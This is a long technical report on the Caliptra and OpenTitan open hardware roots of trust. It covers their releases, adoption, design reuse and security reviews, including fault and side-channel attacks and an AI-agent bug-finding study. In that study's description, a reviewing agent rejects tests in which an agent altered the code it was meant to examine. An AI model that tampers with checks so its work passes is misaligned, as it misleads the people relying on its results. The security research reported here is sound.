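| 2.1 | 15 October 2025 | RTL | 36 |
| 2.2 | No release date public | In development in 2026 | – |

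The first release was a draft for comment. AMD said at the launch that the 0.5 RTL was available, while Russinovich and Kelly wrote for Microsoft that it "will be made available". The Open Compute Project called it "initial code for the industry to harden together", so the companies had probably published something far from complete.

The RTL and boot ROM were due in August 2023, according to the Hot Chips slides, with the runtime firmware to follow immediately. The slides give no version number for that release, but it was very likely 0.9, because the security company NCC Group reviewed that version in August and September. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the boot ROM and the first mutable code, so both existed by then. Version 1.0 took about another six months.

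The February date for version 1.0 comes from the project's roadmap and probably refers to the code. The March date comes from the specification's revision table. Shah reported on 25 April 2024 that the companies had finalized 1.0, but that is the date of the article, not of a later release.

Version 1.2 has no hardware design (RTL) of its own. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, the 1.2 runtime firmware also works with the 1.0 hardware and boot ROM, except for a feature that needs the newer ROM. A company that had already made chips with Caliptra 1.0 could so add most of the 1.2 functions through a firmware update. For 2.0 and 2.1, the list pairs each hardware version only with its own ROM and firmware.

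Version 2.0 has the most detailed record. In October 2024, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) announced a plan to freeze the RTL that month and again after verification in February 2025, with the firmware and finished specification to follow slightly later. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* dates the release to April 2025, and the revision table dates the specification to July. Both dates fit the plan if the April release was the RTL and the documents followed in July.

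Caliptra 2.0 may not have been ready for integrators in April, since they need RTL and a boot ROM that work together. CHIPS Alliance warns them to use version 2.0.2 or later of the 2.0 RTL because earlier versions do not meet the ROM's compatibility requirements. A company that had taped out with the first 2.0 release could have ended up with hardware that did not work properly with the finished ROM.

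A post-quantum method for exchanging keys also arrived late. In October 2024 the project listed it among the priorities for version 2.0, but it came a year later, with version 2.1. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the RTL for 2.1 only about a month after the planned date of September 2025. Version 2.1 also added key management for storage drives that encrypt their own contents. A copy of the 2.1 specification still carried the label "Version 0.1" and a note to add missing links, so the documentation again lagged behind the hardware.

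Version 2.2 will let a server send firmware to the chip over USB. CHIPS Alliance's list of releases did not include it in May 2026. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed October conference talks on it, but there appears to be no public announcement of a finished release.

The same preview covers work by lowRISC, Google and Microsoft to test more of the individual blocks for 2.2, including the VeeR processor. Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) had described a demanding process for every release, with peer-reviewed test plans, formal proofs by outside firms and clean results on checks of signals between differently clocked parts. OpenTitan went to its first tapeout with some of those clock checks unfinished. The later expansion of Caliptra's tests means its developers saw room for better coverage in blocks they had already released, which is compatible with Microsoft's description.

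The comparison with OpenTitan's 43 months is useful but imperfect, because Caliptra's engineers started with an existing processor, deliberately kept the first version small and did not have to design a complete chip. Version 2.0, which covers more of what OpenTitan does, came 30 months after the announcement, and by then the engineers could take blocks from OpenTitan. This suggests that a narrow scope and available parts can shorten the design of a root of trust considerably, but the dates don't show how much each contributed.

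### Which chips contain Caliptra

In late 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to implement Caliptra in their own silicon in 2024, with AMD soon after. If that meant having chips in use in 2024, the target was unrealistic, because version 1.0 was not finished until early that year and even OpenTitan's small microcontroller took eight months to go from RTL freeze to validated samples. If it meant starting to build Caliptra into chip designs, the companies may have met the target. Google was doing so by April 2024, and Shah reported that the first chips would reach the market in 2026.

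The public evidence by vendor is as follows:

| Company | Chip | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEED | AST2700 server-management chip | Manufactured; supports Caliptra |
| ASPEED and Lattice | AST1840 companion chip | Product announcement, May 2026 |
| Axiado | Trusted Control/Compute Unit | Caliptra 1.0 offered as an option |
| AMD | None named | Integration announced; planned for server chips |
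| Google | None named | Part of its security architecture for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs |
| Microsoft | None named | Planned for its own cloud chips |
| Nvidia | None named | Founder; no apparent product commitment |

The clearest case is ASPEED's AST2700, a baseboard management controller, which is a small chip that operators use to monitor, repair and restart a server remotely. ServeTheHome, a server hardware review site, showed the chip on a board and listed Caliptra among its new features. Code for the emulator QEMU supports starting the AST2700 with a Caliptra manifest and refers to silicon revisions A1 and A2. Chipmakers usually call the first version A0, so ASPEED has probably revised the chip at least once. It is not clear how many servers use it.

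ASPEED also worked on the AST1840, which extends a management controller and includes programmable logic from Lattice. Lattice (2026) describes the chip's root of trust as based on Caliptra and its streaming boot as based on Caliptra 2.x. The AST1840 appears to be the first named product to use 2.x, about a year after the 2.0 release.

Axiado sells a chip that combines server management and security. Axiado says Caliptra 1.0 is optional, so some units may not have it. The design also keeps Axiado's own security block, Secure Vault, which handles secure boot, updates and recovery. Axiado says Caliptra measures Secure Vault's firmware before that firmware runs.

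In October 2024, seven or eight months after version 1.0, CHIPS Alliance congratulated AMD, ASPEED and Axiado on integrating Caliptra 1.x "into their products". Integration can mean that the design work is finished, not necessarily that a chip is on sale, and AMD's entry lists no product. The 2.0 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for AMD's server chips and for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips, which is an industry term for a plan to include it in a coming generation.

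In December 2025, Menting wrote that no vendor had announced an individual product line with Caliptra. That was a fair description of the four founders, but ASPEED and Axiado had already announced theirs. She expected progress to speed up in 2026. The AST1840 is a small example of this, but there still appears to be no public confirmation of Caliptra in a named processor or accelerator from any founder.

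Google has come closest to confirming that Caliptra is in AI chips. Its 2024 security document describes Caliptra, in the present tense, as helping to establish trust in firmware on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI accelerators), but doesn't name a chip model. A few months earlier, a Google engineer had told Shah that the company was still integrating Caliptra into its chips, so the document probably describes an architecture that Google was still building. Google mentioned Caliptra again in an April 2026 conference keynote about data centers for TPUs and GPUs, but the summary of the keynote in CHIPS Alliance (2026) doesn't identify a chip.

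TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay*, from August 2025, does not establish that Microsoft was putting Caliptra 2.0 into every new server. It reported that the security technology in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, included Caliptra 2.0, and that Microsoft was putting a security chip of its own, the Azure Integrated HSM, into every new server. But Kelly's slides list Caliptra and this chip separately and do not place one inside the other. Version 2.0 had also come out only four months earlier, too little time to design, make and install a chip based on it.

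In an October 2025 post, Microsoft claimed "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0 but named no devices. Microsoft now lists the Maia 200 AI accelerator and the Cobalt 200 processor among its own chips, but it does not appear to have disclosed whether either contains Caliptra.

Companies often don't disclose which blocks are inside the chips they make for their own use, so Google, Microsoft or AMD may already be running Caliptra in data centers. If their first chips with Caliptra did arrive in 2026, as Shah reported they would, Caliptra took between 22 and 34 months to get from version 1.0 to the market. OpenTitan took 33 months to get from its RTL freeze into Chromebooks. Caliptra's range is too wide, and the evidence too limited, to tell which project moved faster after its design was finished.

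The gap in the record is widest for Nvidia. Menting reports that Nvidia has its own proprietary root of trust for each family of GPUs and data-processing chips, and that it wants to keep the option of using either these or Caliptra. The specification's list of committed users does not include Nvidia. Nvidia engineers remain involved in Caliptra, and two were due to join an October 2026 conference panel on managing AI hardware that would cover it. But Nvidia appears not to have said publicly that any of its AI chips contains Caliptra or that a future one will. For now, anyone planning governance features for Nvidia's chips would probably have to build on its proprietary root of trust or persuade the company to adopt a new one.

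## Cases in which the open designs were reused

Engineers have started from OpenTitan's design in at least five projects. Caliptra's developers took several of its blocks, the chip company Rivos built an integrated version of OpenTitan into a server chip, and university researchers adapted Earl Grey for a research processor. lowRISC and its partners are deriving two more designs from OpenTitan, Earl Grey 2 and Peppermint. All five kept much of the existing logic but changed parts of it or put it in new surroundings, which meant repeating some of the testing. None appears to have published the time from start to tapeout.

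### OpenTitan's blocks inside Caliptra

The source code that CHIPS Alliance publishes for Caliptra has directories named after OpenTitan blocks: aes (encryption), kmac (hashing), csrng, edn and entropy_src (random numbers) and lc_ctrl (lifecycle state). According to lowRISC, many of Caliptra's blocks are based on OpenTitan's designs, and lowRISC's engineers help with block design, integration and verification. Caliptra's developers changed the designs they reused.

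CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes Caliptra's random-number logic as OpenTitan's core code with a new interface to the bus, the wiring through which the processor reads and writes the other blocks. The new interface creates new ways for errors to occur, although the block still generates random numbers in the same way. Caliptra's bus is 64 bits wide and its blocks work with 32 bits, so each block needs extra logic to pick out the correct half. If firmware reads from an address that is not a multiple of four bytes, it gets zeros, so a firmware mistake could put zeros where a key needs random bits even when the generator is working.

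The lifecycle and fuse controllers needed larger changes. These blocks keep the chip's lifecycle state in fuses so that nobody can simply reset it. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reported that engineers from lowRISC, Google and Microsoft presented Caliptra's versions in October 2025 as "enhanced from OpenTitan RTL". The enhancements include several levels of debugging access for chips already in production.

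The lifecycle controller governs one small chip in Earl Grey, but in Caliptra it has to work with a host chip that has its own debugging connections. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* has separate sections on translating the controller's states into the security states of the Caliptra core, on unlocking debugging in production chips, and on which debugging features remain hidden afterwards. These rules are specific to Caliptra, so OpenTitan's tests could not have covered them. An error in the rules could let an attacker use the debugging connection on a chip in normal use.

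### Expanded tests in Caliptra 2.2

Caliptra 2.2 provides the most useful evidence on how far verification carries over when a design is reused. lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and other members of the Open Compute Project have expanded the tests for AES, KMAC and CSRNG, which turns physical noise into usable random numbers. They have also expanded the tests for the VeeR processor and for SPI and I3C, two types of connection between chips. Miguel Osorio of Google and Andreas Kurth of lowRISC were due to present the work on 15 October 2026, according to CHIPS Alliance.

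The new tests are at block level, which means that engineers simulate one block by itself and control all its inputs. Tests of a complete design usually run firmware that uses each block in the normal way, so they rarely produce awkward events such as a reset halfway through an encryption. The engineers used constrained-random testing, which generally works like this:

1. Engineers write rules for which inputs are legal, such as the permitted key lengths.
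2. A program generates large numbers of random input sequences within those rules, with varied timing.
3. A separate software model calculates the correct results, and the test compares them with the block's output.
4. A functional coverage model records which of the planned situations have occurred.
5. The engineers adjust the rules or write specific tests to reach the situations that are still missing.

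Small changes to a block can add a lot to this work. AES has three key lengths and can encrypt or decrypt, which makes six combinations. Adding a byte-order option doubles that to 12, and in each combination the block must also respond correctly to a reset or an error at any point.

CHIPS Alliance's short description of the talk does not explain why these blocks needed more tests, but the specification suggests some reasons. Version 2.1 added such a byte-order option to AES. It also let AES work on data that a separate engine moves in and out of memory, and it added a hashing engine for SHA3, apparently based on KMAC. Any earlier tests of the original blocks could not have covered these functions.

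The blocks also have to follow rules that did not exist in OpenTitan. When someone opens a Caliptra chip for debugging, the hardware wipes all the encryption engines. Firmware must then wait until each engine signals that it is ready, because starting too early can cause a fatal error. OpenTitan's test programs communicate with a block through OpenTitan's bus, so Caliptra's engineers probably had to adapt those programs before running them.

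Gaps in OpenTitan's own testing may explain some of the work, but probably not the work on AES. In OpenTitan's status table, all three versions of AES are at V2S, a high grade that includes tests of security countermeasures. CSRNG is only at V1. KMAC and the fuse controller each fell from V2S in version 2.0.0 to V0 in version 3.0.0. It is unclear which versions Caliptra's developers copied.

These drops are common. Of the 25 blocks with more than one version in the table, 11 have a lower verification grade in the newest version than in the one before it. An outside integrator that also changes the bus has even less reason than OpenTitan's own engineers to rely on an earlier version's grade.

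But not all of the 2.2 work resulted from reusing OpenTitan. CHIPS Alliance explains the work as a response to rising security demands, so part of it may reflect a higher standard that the developers would have applied to any block. The VeeR processor also needed repeated work, and it is a reused design that did not come from OpenTitan. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the engineering company Antmicro took over VeeR's maintenance and prepared it for Caliptra 2.0 with new functions and more verification. Its tests were expanded again for 2.2.

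The Caliptra specification does not list the random-number block among the changes in 2.0, so the block was probably already in version 1.x. If so, its expanded tests came more than two years after version 1.0. If the tests reveal a hardware fault, correcting the source code will not help early adopters that have already made their chips.

No one appears to have published how many faults the new tests found or how long the tests took to write. Those figures would largely settle how well verification carries over to reused designs. If the tests found almost nothing, integrators could reasonably rely on much of the earlier testing. If they found serious faults in AES, which already had a high grade in OpenTitan, that would be strong evidence that integrators should test reused blocks almost as thoroughly as new ones.

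Even so, lowRISC's engineers already knew the OpenTitan blocks when they began testing, and they used the same method as for OpenTitan. Osorio and Kurth also planned to present a reusable framework for testing such blocks, which could reduce the work for the next integrator. The knowledge and tools seem easier to reuse than the test results.

### Darjeeling in Rivos's server chip

Rivos helped develop Darjeeling, OpenTitan's integrated design, because it needed a root of trust inside the server chips it was designing for AI workloads. According to lowRISC, when the partners published the early version in November 2023, Rivos's founder Mark Hayter said they had built on Rivos's experience with large chips to produce a design suited to chiplets. Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine in one package.

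Rivos then changed the design. In early 2025 Hayter told the technology news site The Stack that the company had "taken it and tweaked it" so that it could sit on the same piece of silicon as the rest of the chip. Each chiplet contains a copy, so the chiplets can check whether they can trust one another. Rivos does not appear to have published a list of its changes or of the tests it repeated.

Some of the differences from Earl Grey are public. OpenTitan's datasheet for Darjeeling describes a fast part, which runs at 1 GHz in one example, and a slower part for peripherals, at 250 MHz. Darjeeling supports only a light sleep mode. An integrator has to check again that signals pass correctly between the parts with different clocks. The Earl Grey team had not finished this type of check when it froze its first design.

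The tapeout date is uncertain. The timeline on OpenTitan's website has an October 2025 entry headed "Darjeeling tapeout", but the text describes Rivos provisioning the root of trust. OpenTitan's news page lists a Rivos article on this step from the same month, and its title includes the phrase "During SoC Production". Provisioning involves loading keys into chips that already exist, so the tapeout must have happened earlier, probably by several months.

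This leaves 23 months between the early release and the announcement about provisioning. Earl Grey took a similar time, 20 months, to get from its first RTL freeze to the start of production, but Darjeeling's period started from a less finished design. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) still described Darjeeling as announced but not fully implemented. Rivos also had to finish the rest of a server chip, which may have determined the schedule more than the root of trust did.

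Of the five cases, Darjeeling is the most relevant to AI governance, because Rivos put an open root of trust into a large chip meant for AI workloads. By January 2026 the design was in production at Rivos, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026). But lowRISC also says the chips are not for sale on the open market, so outside researchers cannot buy one to test.

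### A university version of Earl Grey

Ciani and colleagues, at the University of Bologna and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, wanted an integrated root of trust for research chips. Darjeeling was not ready, so they adapted Earl Grey, which had already worked in silicon. They kept its digital logic and used OpenTitan's scripts to generate a modified top level.

Most of the additions to OpenTitan connect it to a host chip. They include a bridge between OpenTitan's bus and the host's, a mailbox for requests, and a memory engine that feeds data to the encryption hardware more quickly. Hashing ran up to 2.7 times as fast as in the original OpenTitan. Other additions let the design boot without fuses and built-in flash memory, which a factory might not offer. In a 22-nanometer process, the root of trust occupies 1.7 of the chip's 7.28 square millimeters.

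The researchers left out the analog block that contains Earl Grey's physical sensors, although they call it critical to OpenTitan's security. They also replaced the source of randomness with a shift register, a simple circuit whose output anyone can predict if they know its design and starting state. That is acceptable for measuring speed, but a product that made its keys this way would not be secure. "Silicon-ready" in the paper's subtitle therefore means only that the design can be manufactured.

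Any integrator would benefit from a build system like theirs, which pulls in OpenTitan's code from its public repository and keeps their own additions separate. This makes later bug fixes easier to adopt, whereas a company that edits its own copy has to transfer each fix by hand. Rizzo cites a study by Sam Boysel and Adrienn Lawson, who estimate that maintaining private copies takes 5,160 hours of labor per release cycle, or about two and a half years of one person's time. Their study is about open-source software, and the figure for a chip design could be quite different.

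### Earl Grey 2 and Peppermint

Earl Grey 2 is a test of reuse by the people who know the design best. lowRISC (2026) lists four main changes:

- **Memory protection.** The processor gains optional support for CHERI, a technology that limits which memory each piece of software can reach.
- **Post-quantum cryptography.** The chip will support more of the new standards, which need larger memories and faster accelerators.
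- **Connections.** A new I3C block will let the chip communicate with more devices, particularly in data centers.
- **Manufacturing.** The chip moves to a different process to save space and power.

These changes affect much of the chip. The newest versions of the Ibex processor, the public-key accelerator, KMAC and the fuse controller are at V0 in OpenTitan's table. The table does not link them to Earl Grey 2, but the new accelerator fits the redesign that lowRISC describes for the second generation, which is meant partly to make the accelerator easier to protect against physical attacks. The engineers will therefore have to retest some of the chip's most important security blocks.

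Reuse helps more with software. According to lowRISC, CHERI is optional, so customers can keep using software certified for the first chip without changing it.

The first Earl Grey may now be in servers as well as Chromebooks. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the production chip as "integrated into servers and Chromebooks", although the passage gives no details of the deployment. lowRISC plans to recommend Earl Grey 2 for new products only after it has been proven in the market, and calls the first commercial deployment critical to proving the quality of the new blocks. Since lowRISC has reason to promote the chip, its caution suggests that it does not expect the first chip's reputation to be enough to establish the quality of the second.

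Peppermint is a smaller integrated root of trust for devices such as wearables. lowRISC announced it in August 2026 with Sesame AI, which is developing smart glasses. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), the partners plan to design it in the second half of 2026 and complete the software and verification in the first half of 2027. If they keep to this schedule, they will finish within ten months of the announcement. That would be much faster than Earl Grey, which took 43 months to reach its first RTL freeze, but Peppermint does much less. The schedule is also only a forecast, and OpenTitan's early forecasts were much too optimistic.

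### Paying for help with an open design

Some companies will prefer to buy a finished product. In September 2026 the chip company Rambus announced a proprietary root of trust that runs beside an unmodified Caliptra core (*Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*, reproduced by Design & Reuse). Rambus offers drivers, support for certification, and protection against induced faults and against attacks that measure power use or similar signals. Caliptra leaves most of these jobs to integrators. Rambus claims its product speeds up deployment, but gives no figure and names no customer.

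The buyer gives up some openness in return. Microsoft says Caliptra's developers publish the test programs and coverage reports for every release, so a buyer can inspect the core and its testing. But Rambus's proprietary block controls communication between the core, the host processor and other parts of the chip. Measurements might therefore pass through proprietary logic before they reach the open core.

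This would be a serious drawback for an international agreement. An inspector could compare the core of a sampled chip with the public design, but would need Rambus's confidential design to check the block around it. Without that design, the inspector would have to trust Rambus not to alter the measurements.

OpenTitan also reserves some material for paying members, who get full verification reports, documents for integration and certification, and checklists for tapeout, with more available at higher membership levels. Anyone may still build a chip from the public code without joining. lowRISC also offers a free membership to universities, non-profits and public bodies, and negotiates the benefits case by case. An international inspectorate might be able to get the verification reports that way.

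### Work that reuse leaves to the integrator

Like Caliptra, OpenTitan leaves integrators to obtain the parts that depend on the factory, usually from private suppliers. Connecting these parts to the open design takes extra work. According to Google's copy of the documentation, each type of fuse memory needs its own translation layer to work with OpenTitan's fuse controller. An integrator that changes factories may have to write and test a new layer.

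The integrator also has to test how the root of trust works with the rest of the chip. If the physical layout is new, the integrator has to repeat physical attack tests on the finished product, because power use and sensitivity to faults depend on the layout as well as the logic. lowRISC sells help with integration, certification and moving to a new factory, which implies that its customers still find these jobs substantial.

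The public dates cover only fragments of this work:

| Case | Start of the record | End of the record | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan blocks in Caliptra | No separate date | No separate date | – |
| Darjeeling at Rivos | Early release, November 2023 | Provisioning announced, October 2025 | 23 |
| University version | No date | No date | – |
| Earl Grey 2 | Work under way by March 2026 | Design continues through June 2027 (planned) | about 15 |
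| Peppermint | Announcement, August 2026 | Verification complete by June 2027 (planned) | up to 10 |

These figures cannot show how much time reuse saved. Nobody has built the same chip both with and without an open design, and the five projects differ in size, purpose and starting point. Only Darjeeling's interval ends with a manufactured chip, and nobody has published how much of that time Rivos spent on the root of trust.

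Almost all of the evidence also comes from the projects themselves or from companies that sell related products. They have good reason to publicize successful reuse, while a company that gave up on one of the designs has little reason to say so. The five cases probably make reuse look easier than it is for a typical chipmaker, especially since lowRISC's engineers worked on at least four of them.

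## Security reviews and tests of the two designs

Engineers who build OpenTitan or Caliptra into a chip inherit any flaws left in the design. Reviewers have looked for them since at least 2022. The early reviews caught serious weaknesses while the designers could still correct them cheaply, but a November 2026 study using AI agents found dozens more. Engineers who reuse either design therefore benefit from a lot of finished security work, but they still have to plan for undiscovered flaws.

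### Reviews before manufacture

In a fault attack, someone disturbs a running chip, for example by briefly changing its supply voltage, so that it skips a check or makes a mistake. *SYNFI* tested how well parts of OpenTitan would withstand such faults, about a year before the first tapeout. The team, from Google, lowRISC and Graz University of Technology, tested the netlist, the list of gates and wires that synthesis software produces from the RTL. Synthesis can remove defenses that are present in the RTL, because they often consist of duplicate circuits, which the software tends to delete to save space.

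The team's tool makes two copies of a small circuit and changes how one or more gates behave in one of them. A solver then searches for any case in which the altered copy gives a wrong output without raising an alarm. The search covers every combination of the faults and circuit states that the engineers specify, whereas an ordinary simulation covers only the faults someone tries.

The AES encryption block had no protection against faults at that point, and single faults in several of its control circuits could break its security. In the circuit that counts encryption rounds, 10 of 18 single faults changed the count. The engineers added duplicate counters and an error check, which made the circuit almost eight times as large. When they retested one representative state, no single fault got past the check, but about 45 of 34,652 combinations of two faults did. The lifecycle controller and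 the processor's lockstep mode already had defenses, which withstood or detected at least single faults. The team did not analyze the whole chip.

Caliptra had its first outside review before version 1.0. Microsoft hired NCC Group to do it under SAFE, the Open Compute Project's review scheme. Two consultants spent 30 person-days between 16 August and 14 September 2023 reviewing the boot ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 findings, with two rated high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

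One of the high-risk flaws was in the boot ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing accelerator with the host chip, so a malicious host could have made Caliptra approve one firmware image and run another. The other was in the code that derives identities for other parts of the chip, where a change for one component could alter the key used to sign for another.

By 13 October, Caliptra's developers had fixed 25 of the findings and accepted the risk of the remaining one, which was informational. They could fix the boot ROM within a month because it was still only source code.

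The consultants also recommended changing the hardware so that Caliptra no longer shares the accelerator. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists this change for version 2.0. It does not attribute the change to the review, but a connection seems likely. Chips with Caliptra 1.x still have the shared accelerator and depend on the corrected firmware to use it safely.

Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one such error, which had low impact. But the firmware contained hundreds of sections that switch off some of Rust's checks, too many to review in the time available. The review excluded the RTL, apart from a brief look at the logic for elliptic-curve signatures.

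The consultants were less satisfied with the defenses against faults. Programmers had to mark each function they wanted to protect, and had marked only some functions, all in the boot ROM. The consultants compared adding such defenses throughout a large program to whack-a-mole. They recommended hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltages or timing, a type of countermeasure that Caliptra leaves to integrators.

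### Measuring what chips and accelerators leak

A side-channel attack infers secrets from physical measurements, such as a chip's power use while it calculates. Reviewers can look for likely leaks in the source code, but only measurements on a finished chip show how much it leaks.

Fraunhofer AISEC, which tested OpenTitan's engineering and production chips, has not published how many weaknesses it found or how serious they were. Its laboratory offers side-channel analysis, fault injection and tests of secure boot. It says the resulting improvements "benefit future tape-outs and deployments". This suggests that some improvements may require new hardware and so may be missing from chips already in use. The laboratory is now an official OpenTitan partner and announced its results jointly with lowRISC, so its general praise of the project is weak evidence of the chips' security.

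There is much more public detail on Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum signatures. In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* that they had recovered parts of the accelerator's secret signing key from 10,000 power traces (recordings of power use during an operation), with a 99.99% success rate. Comparable attacks on similar hardware had needed at least 66,000 traces. They argue that an attacker could work out the rest of the key and forge signatures. They tested a development version from October 2024 on a programmable test board, so an attack on a finished chip could need a quite different number of traces.

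In *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, Saarinen (2025) simulated the version released on 16 May 2025 and still found leakage. The usual defense is masking, which splits each secret into random shares so that measuring one share reveals nothing. According to Saarinen, the designers had masked only two steps of the calculation, and the secret keys entered the accelerator unmasked. He cautioned that leakage does not always allow efficient key recovery. Adams Bridge processes many bits at once, so an attacker may learn little about each one.

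The designers added more functions in version 2.1, but the protection apparently remained partial. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) describes an accelerator that masks the first layer of an important calculation and then combines the shares. The later layers rely partly on shuffling the order of operations for protection.

Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, checked the masking with software. Their first pass flagged 363 wires in one module. Further checks proved 198 of them secure against the simplest type of attack. That left 165 for the designers to examine, some or all of which may turn out to be harmless.

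Full masking would take a lot of chip area. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) puts the area overhead of Caliptra's existing masked implementation at about six times, and proposes a much smaller circuit for one step.

All these attacks require physical access to the chip. A state that operates the chips under an international agreement would have unlimited time to measure them. If it extracted the signing key, it could forge reports that a verifier would accept.

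### AI agents and 64 confirmed findings

The largest public set of findings comes from MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents that MacDonald and colleagues described in November 2026. Ordinary bug-finding tools often look for crashes, but a root of trust can fail without crashing, for example by carrying out a command from an unauthorized caller. To recognize such a failure, a tool needs information about what each part of the design is supposed to trust.

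The system therefore gives every agent the project's threat model, a document of at most 90 lines on what needs protecting and from whom. It then works as follows:

1. One agent surveys the project and summarizes its boot stages, trust boundaries and deliberate defenses.
2. Other agents examine one source file each and propose findings.
3. Another agent merges duplicates.
4. A reviewing agent rejects findings that the code and threat model do not support.
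5. Another agent tries to reproduce each remaining finding as a test in the project's own simulator or test tools.
6. The reviewing agent checks the test and rejects it if, for example, it changed the code it was supposed to examine.

This background matters because good security code can look faulty. OpenTitan repeats some checks right after making them, and it stores "true" and "false" as long bit patterns so that one flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. A tool without the threat model might report the repeated checks as mistakes and miss places where a check should be repeated but isn't. In scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, maintainers accepted all 24 of the system's findings when it had the threat model and 76% when it did not.

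The six targets contain 72,200 lines of code:

| Target | Lines | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 12,500 | 9, with three AI models | 37 |
| Boot ROM and protocols for Caliptra's second controller | 12,800 | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra code that derives identities for other components | 14,300 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first replaceable boot stage | 1,300 | 1 | 3 |
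| OpenTitan's Earl Grey top-level RTL | 23,500 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT, firmware for server roots of trust | 7,800 | 1 | 10 |

Maintainers confirmed that all 64 findings were previously unknown and security-relevant. A scan cost between $7.62 and $180, depending on the target and model. At those prices, the 14 scans in the table cost about $1,060 altogether, or less than $17 per confirmed finding. This excludes the maintainers' time checking the results, which was probably worth much more.

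The study found fewer than 64 distinct bugs, because it counts a bug again each time another scan of the runtime firmware finds it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 24 findings come down to 16 distinct issues when matched by location in the code. The other two models produced 13 confirmed findings, some of which overlap with these. That implies 16 to 27 distinct bugs in the runtime firmware and roughly 43 to 54 across all six targets.

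MacDonald and colleagues also tested the system on known bugs. They went through 295 changes that Caliptra's developers made between the release of firmware 2.1.0 in March 2026 and 27 October 2026. These included fixes for 34 security-relevant bugs in the released code. Five of the bugs have CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalog. The developers fixed another 22 without requesting a number, and the other seven fixes were hardening, such as erasing secrets from memory after use.

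Only one of the five CVEs, CVE-2026-5818, was rated high severity. It let attackers bypass authentication for updates to the second controller's firmware. Usage reporting or license checks would probably run on this controller, so the bug could have undermined a governance feature even if the feature's own code was correct. An early prototype of MJOLNIR had found another of the five, CVE-2026-7328, in which the firmware accepted some commands without checking the caller's privileges.

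The system found 17 of the 34 known bugs with the better of two models and ten with the other. Five scans of the runtime firmware with the same model found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. Both results suggest that many bugs remain.

In 2023, NCC Group made 11 of its 26 findings in the Caliptra code that derives identities. The AI system's 2026 scan of that code reported none. The code may well have improved, but the reviewing agent may also have rejected real bugs. It rejected all seven candidates in that scan, and with the same model it wrongly rejected eight of the 18 known bugs that the other agents had found.

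### How serious the findings are

Caliptra's maintainers often disagreed about whether a finding was a real bug. At least two of them labeled the same 56 findings, some of which came from simpler tools that the study used for comparison. They agreed 51% of the time, which is no better than chance given how often each called a finding real. One maintainer rejected 32 of the 56 findings and another rejected 15.

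The disagreement was largely about which bugs should count as security-relevant. Under the study's definition, a bug is security-relevant if it lets an attacker violate a security goal, or if the code lacks a defense that the threat model requires. The stricter maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw without needing anything else. A missing defense often helps only an attacker who can also mount a physical attack or find a second flaw.

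MacDonald and colleagues, who also developed the tool, settled the 26 disputes by rechecking the code and the threat model, and concluded that 20 were bugs. At least six of the 37 confirmed findings in the runtime firmware depend on these decisions. The study does not separate working attacks from missing defenses, so its 64 findings are best read as places where the code does not meet the projects' own rules. Some of these places would be useless to an attacker.

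The eight OpenTitan findings look fairly solid by this standard. The maintainers confirmed all eight, and the system reproduced seven in simulation, which it cannot do when the only problem is a missing defense against induced faults.

It is not known whether the Earl Grey chips in Chromebooks have the five RTL bugs. MacDonald and colleagues scanned one version of the code but do not say which, and the OpenTitan documentation they cite is from October 2026. Production of the chip had started by February 2025. The public code has changed since then, partly for the second-generation chip, so the bugs could be newer than the production design or have been in it from the start. The researchers are withholding the details until the projects have released fixes. The maintainers could find out by comparing the affected files with the production version.

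### Whether openness helped

These reviews could be read as evidence for or against the security value of public code. Researchers may have found and fixed the flaws because the code was public. But it had been public for years before an AI system found them, which may show that publishing code achieves little.

The early reviews support the first conclusion less than they might seem to. Microsoft paid for NCC Group's work, and Fraunhofer AISEC cooperated with the design teams. The SYNFI team used a netlist built with a commercial cell library, which outsiders would not normally have. A company with a closed design could arrange all of this under confidentiality agreements and could also run an AI system on its own code.

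Adams Bridge is a better example of what openness adds. University researchers could analyze it without asking for access, and Saarinen presented his results two weeks after the release he examined. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) counts three independent analyses of the accelerator in 2025 and 2026. Openness also lets anyone considering Caliptra read the list of 34 bugs, while a buyer of a closed root of trust might never learn about similar ones.

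The second conclusion depends on how old the bugs are, which the study does not report. At least nine of the 34 known bugs involve features added in Caliptra 2.0 or 2.1, such as the second controller, post-quantum cryptography and key management for storage drives, so these nine can have been in a release for at most about 18 months. OpenTitan would be a stronger case, since much of its code has been public since 2019. If the five RTL bugs are several years old, both the public and the project's nightly tests missed them.

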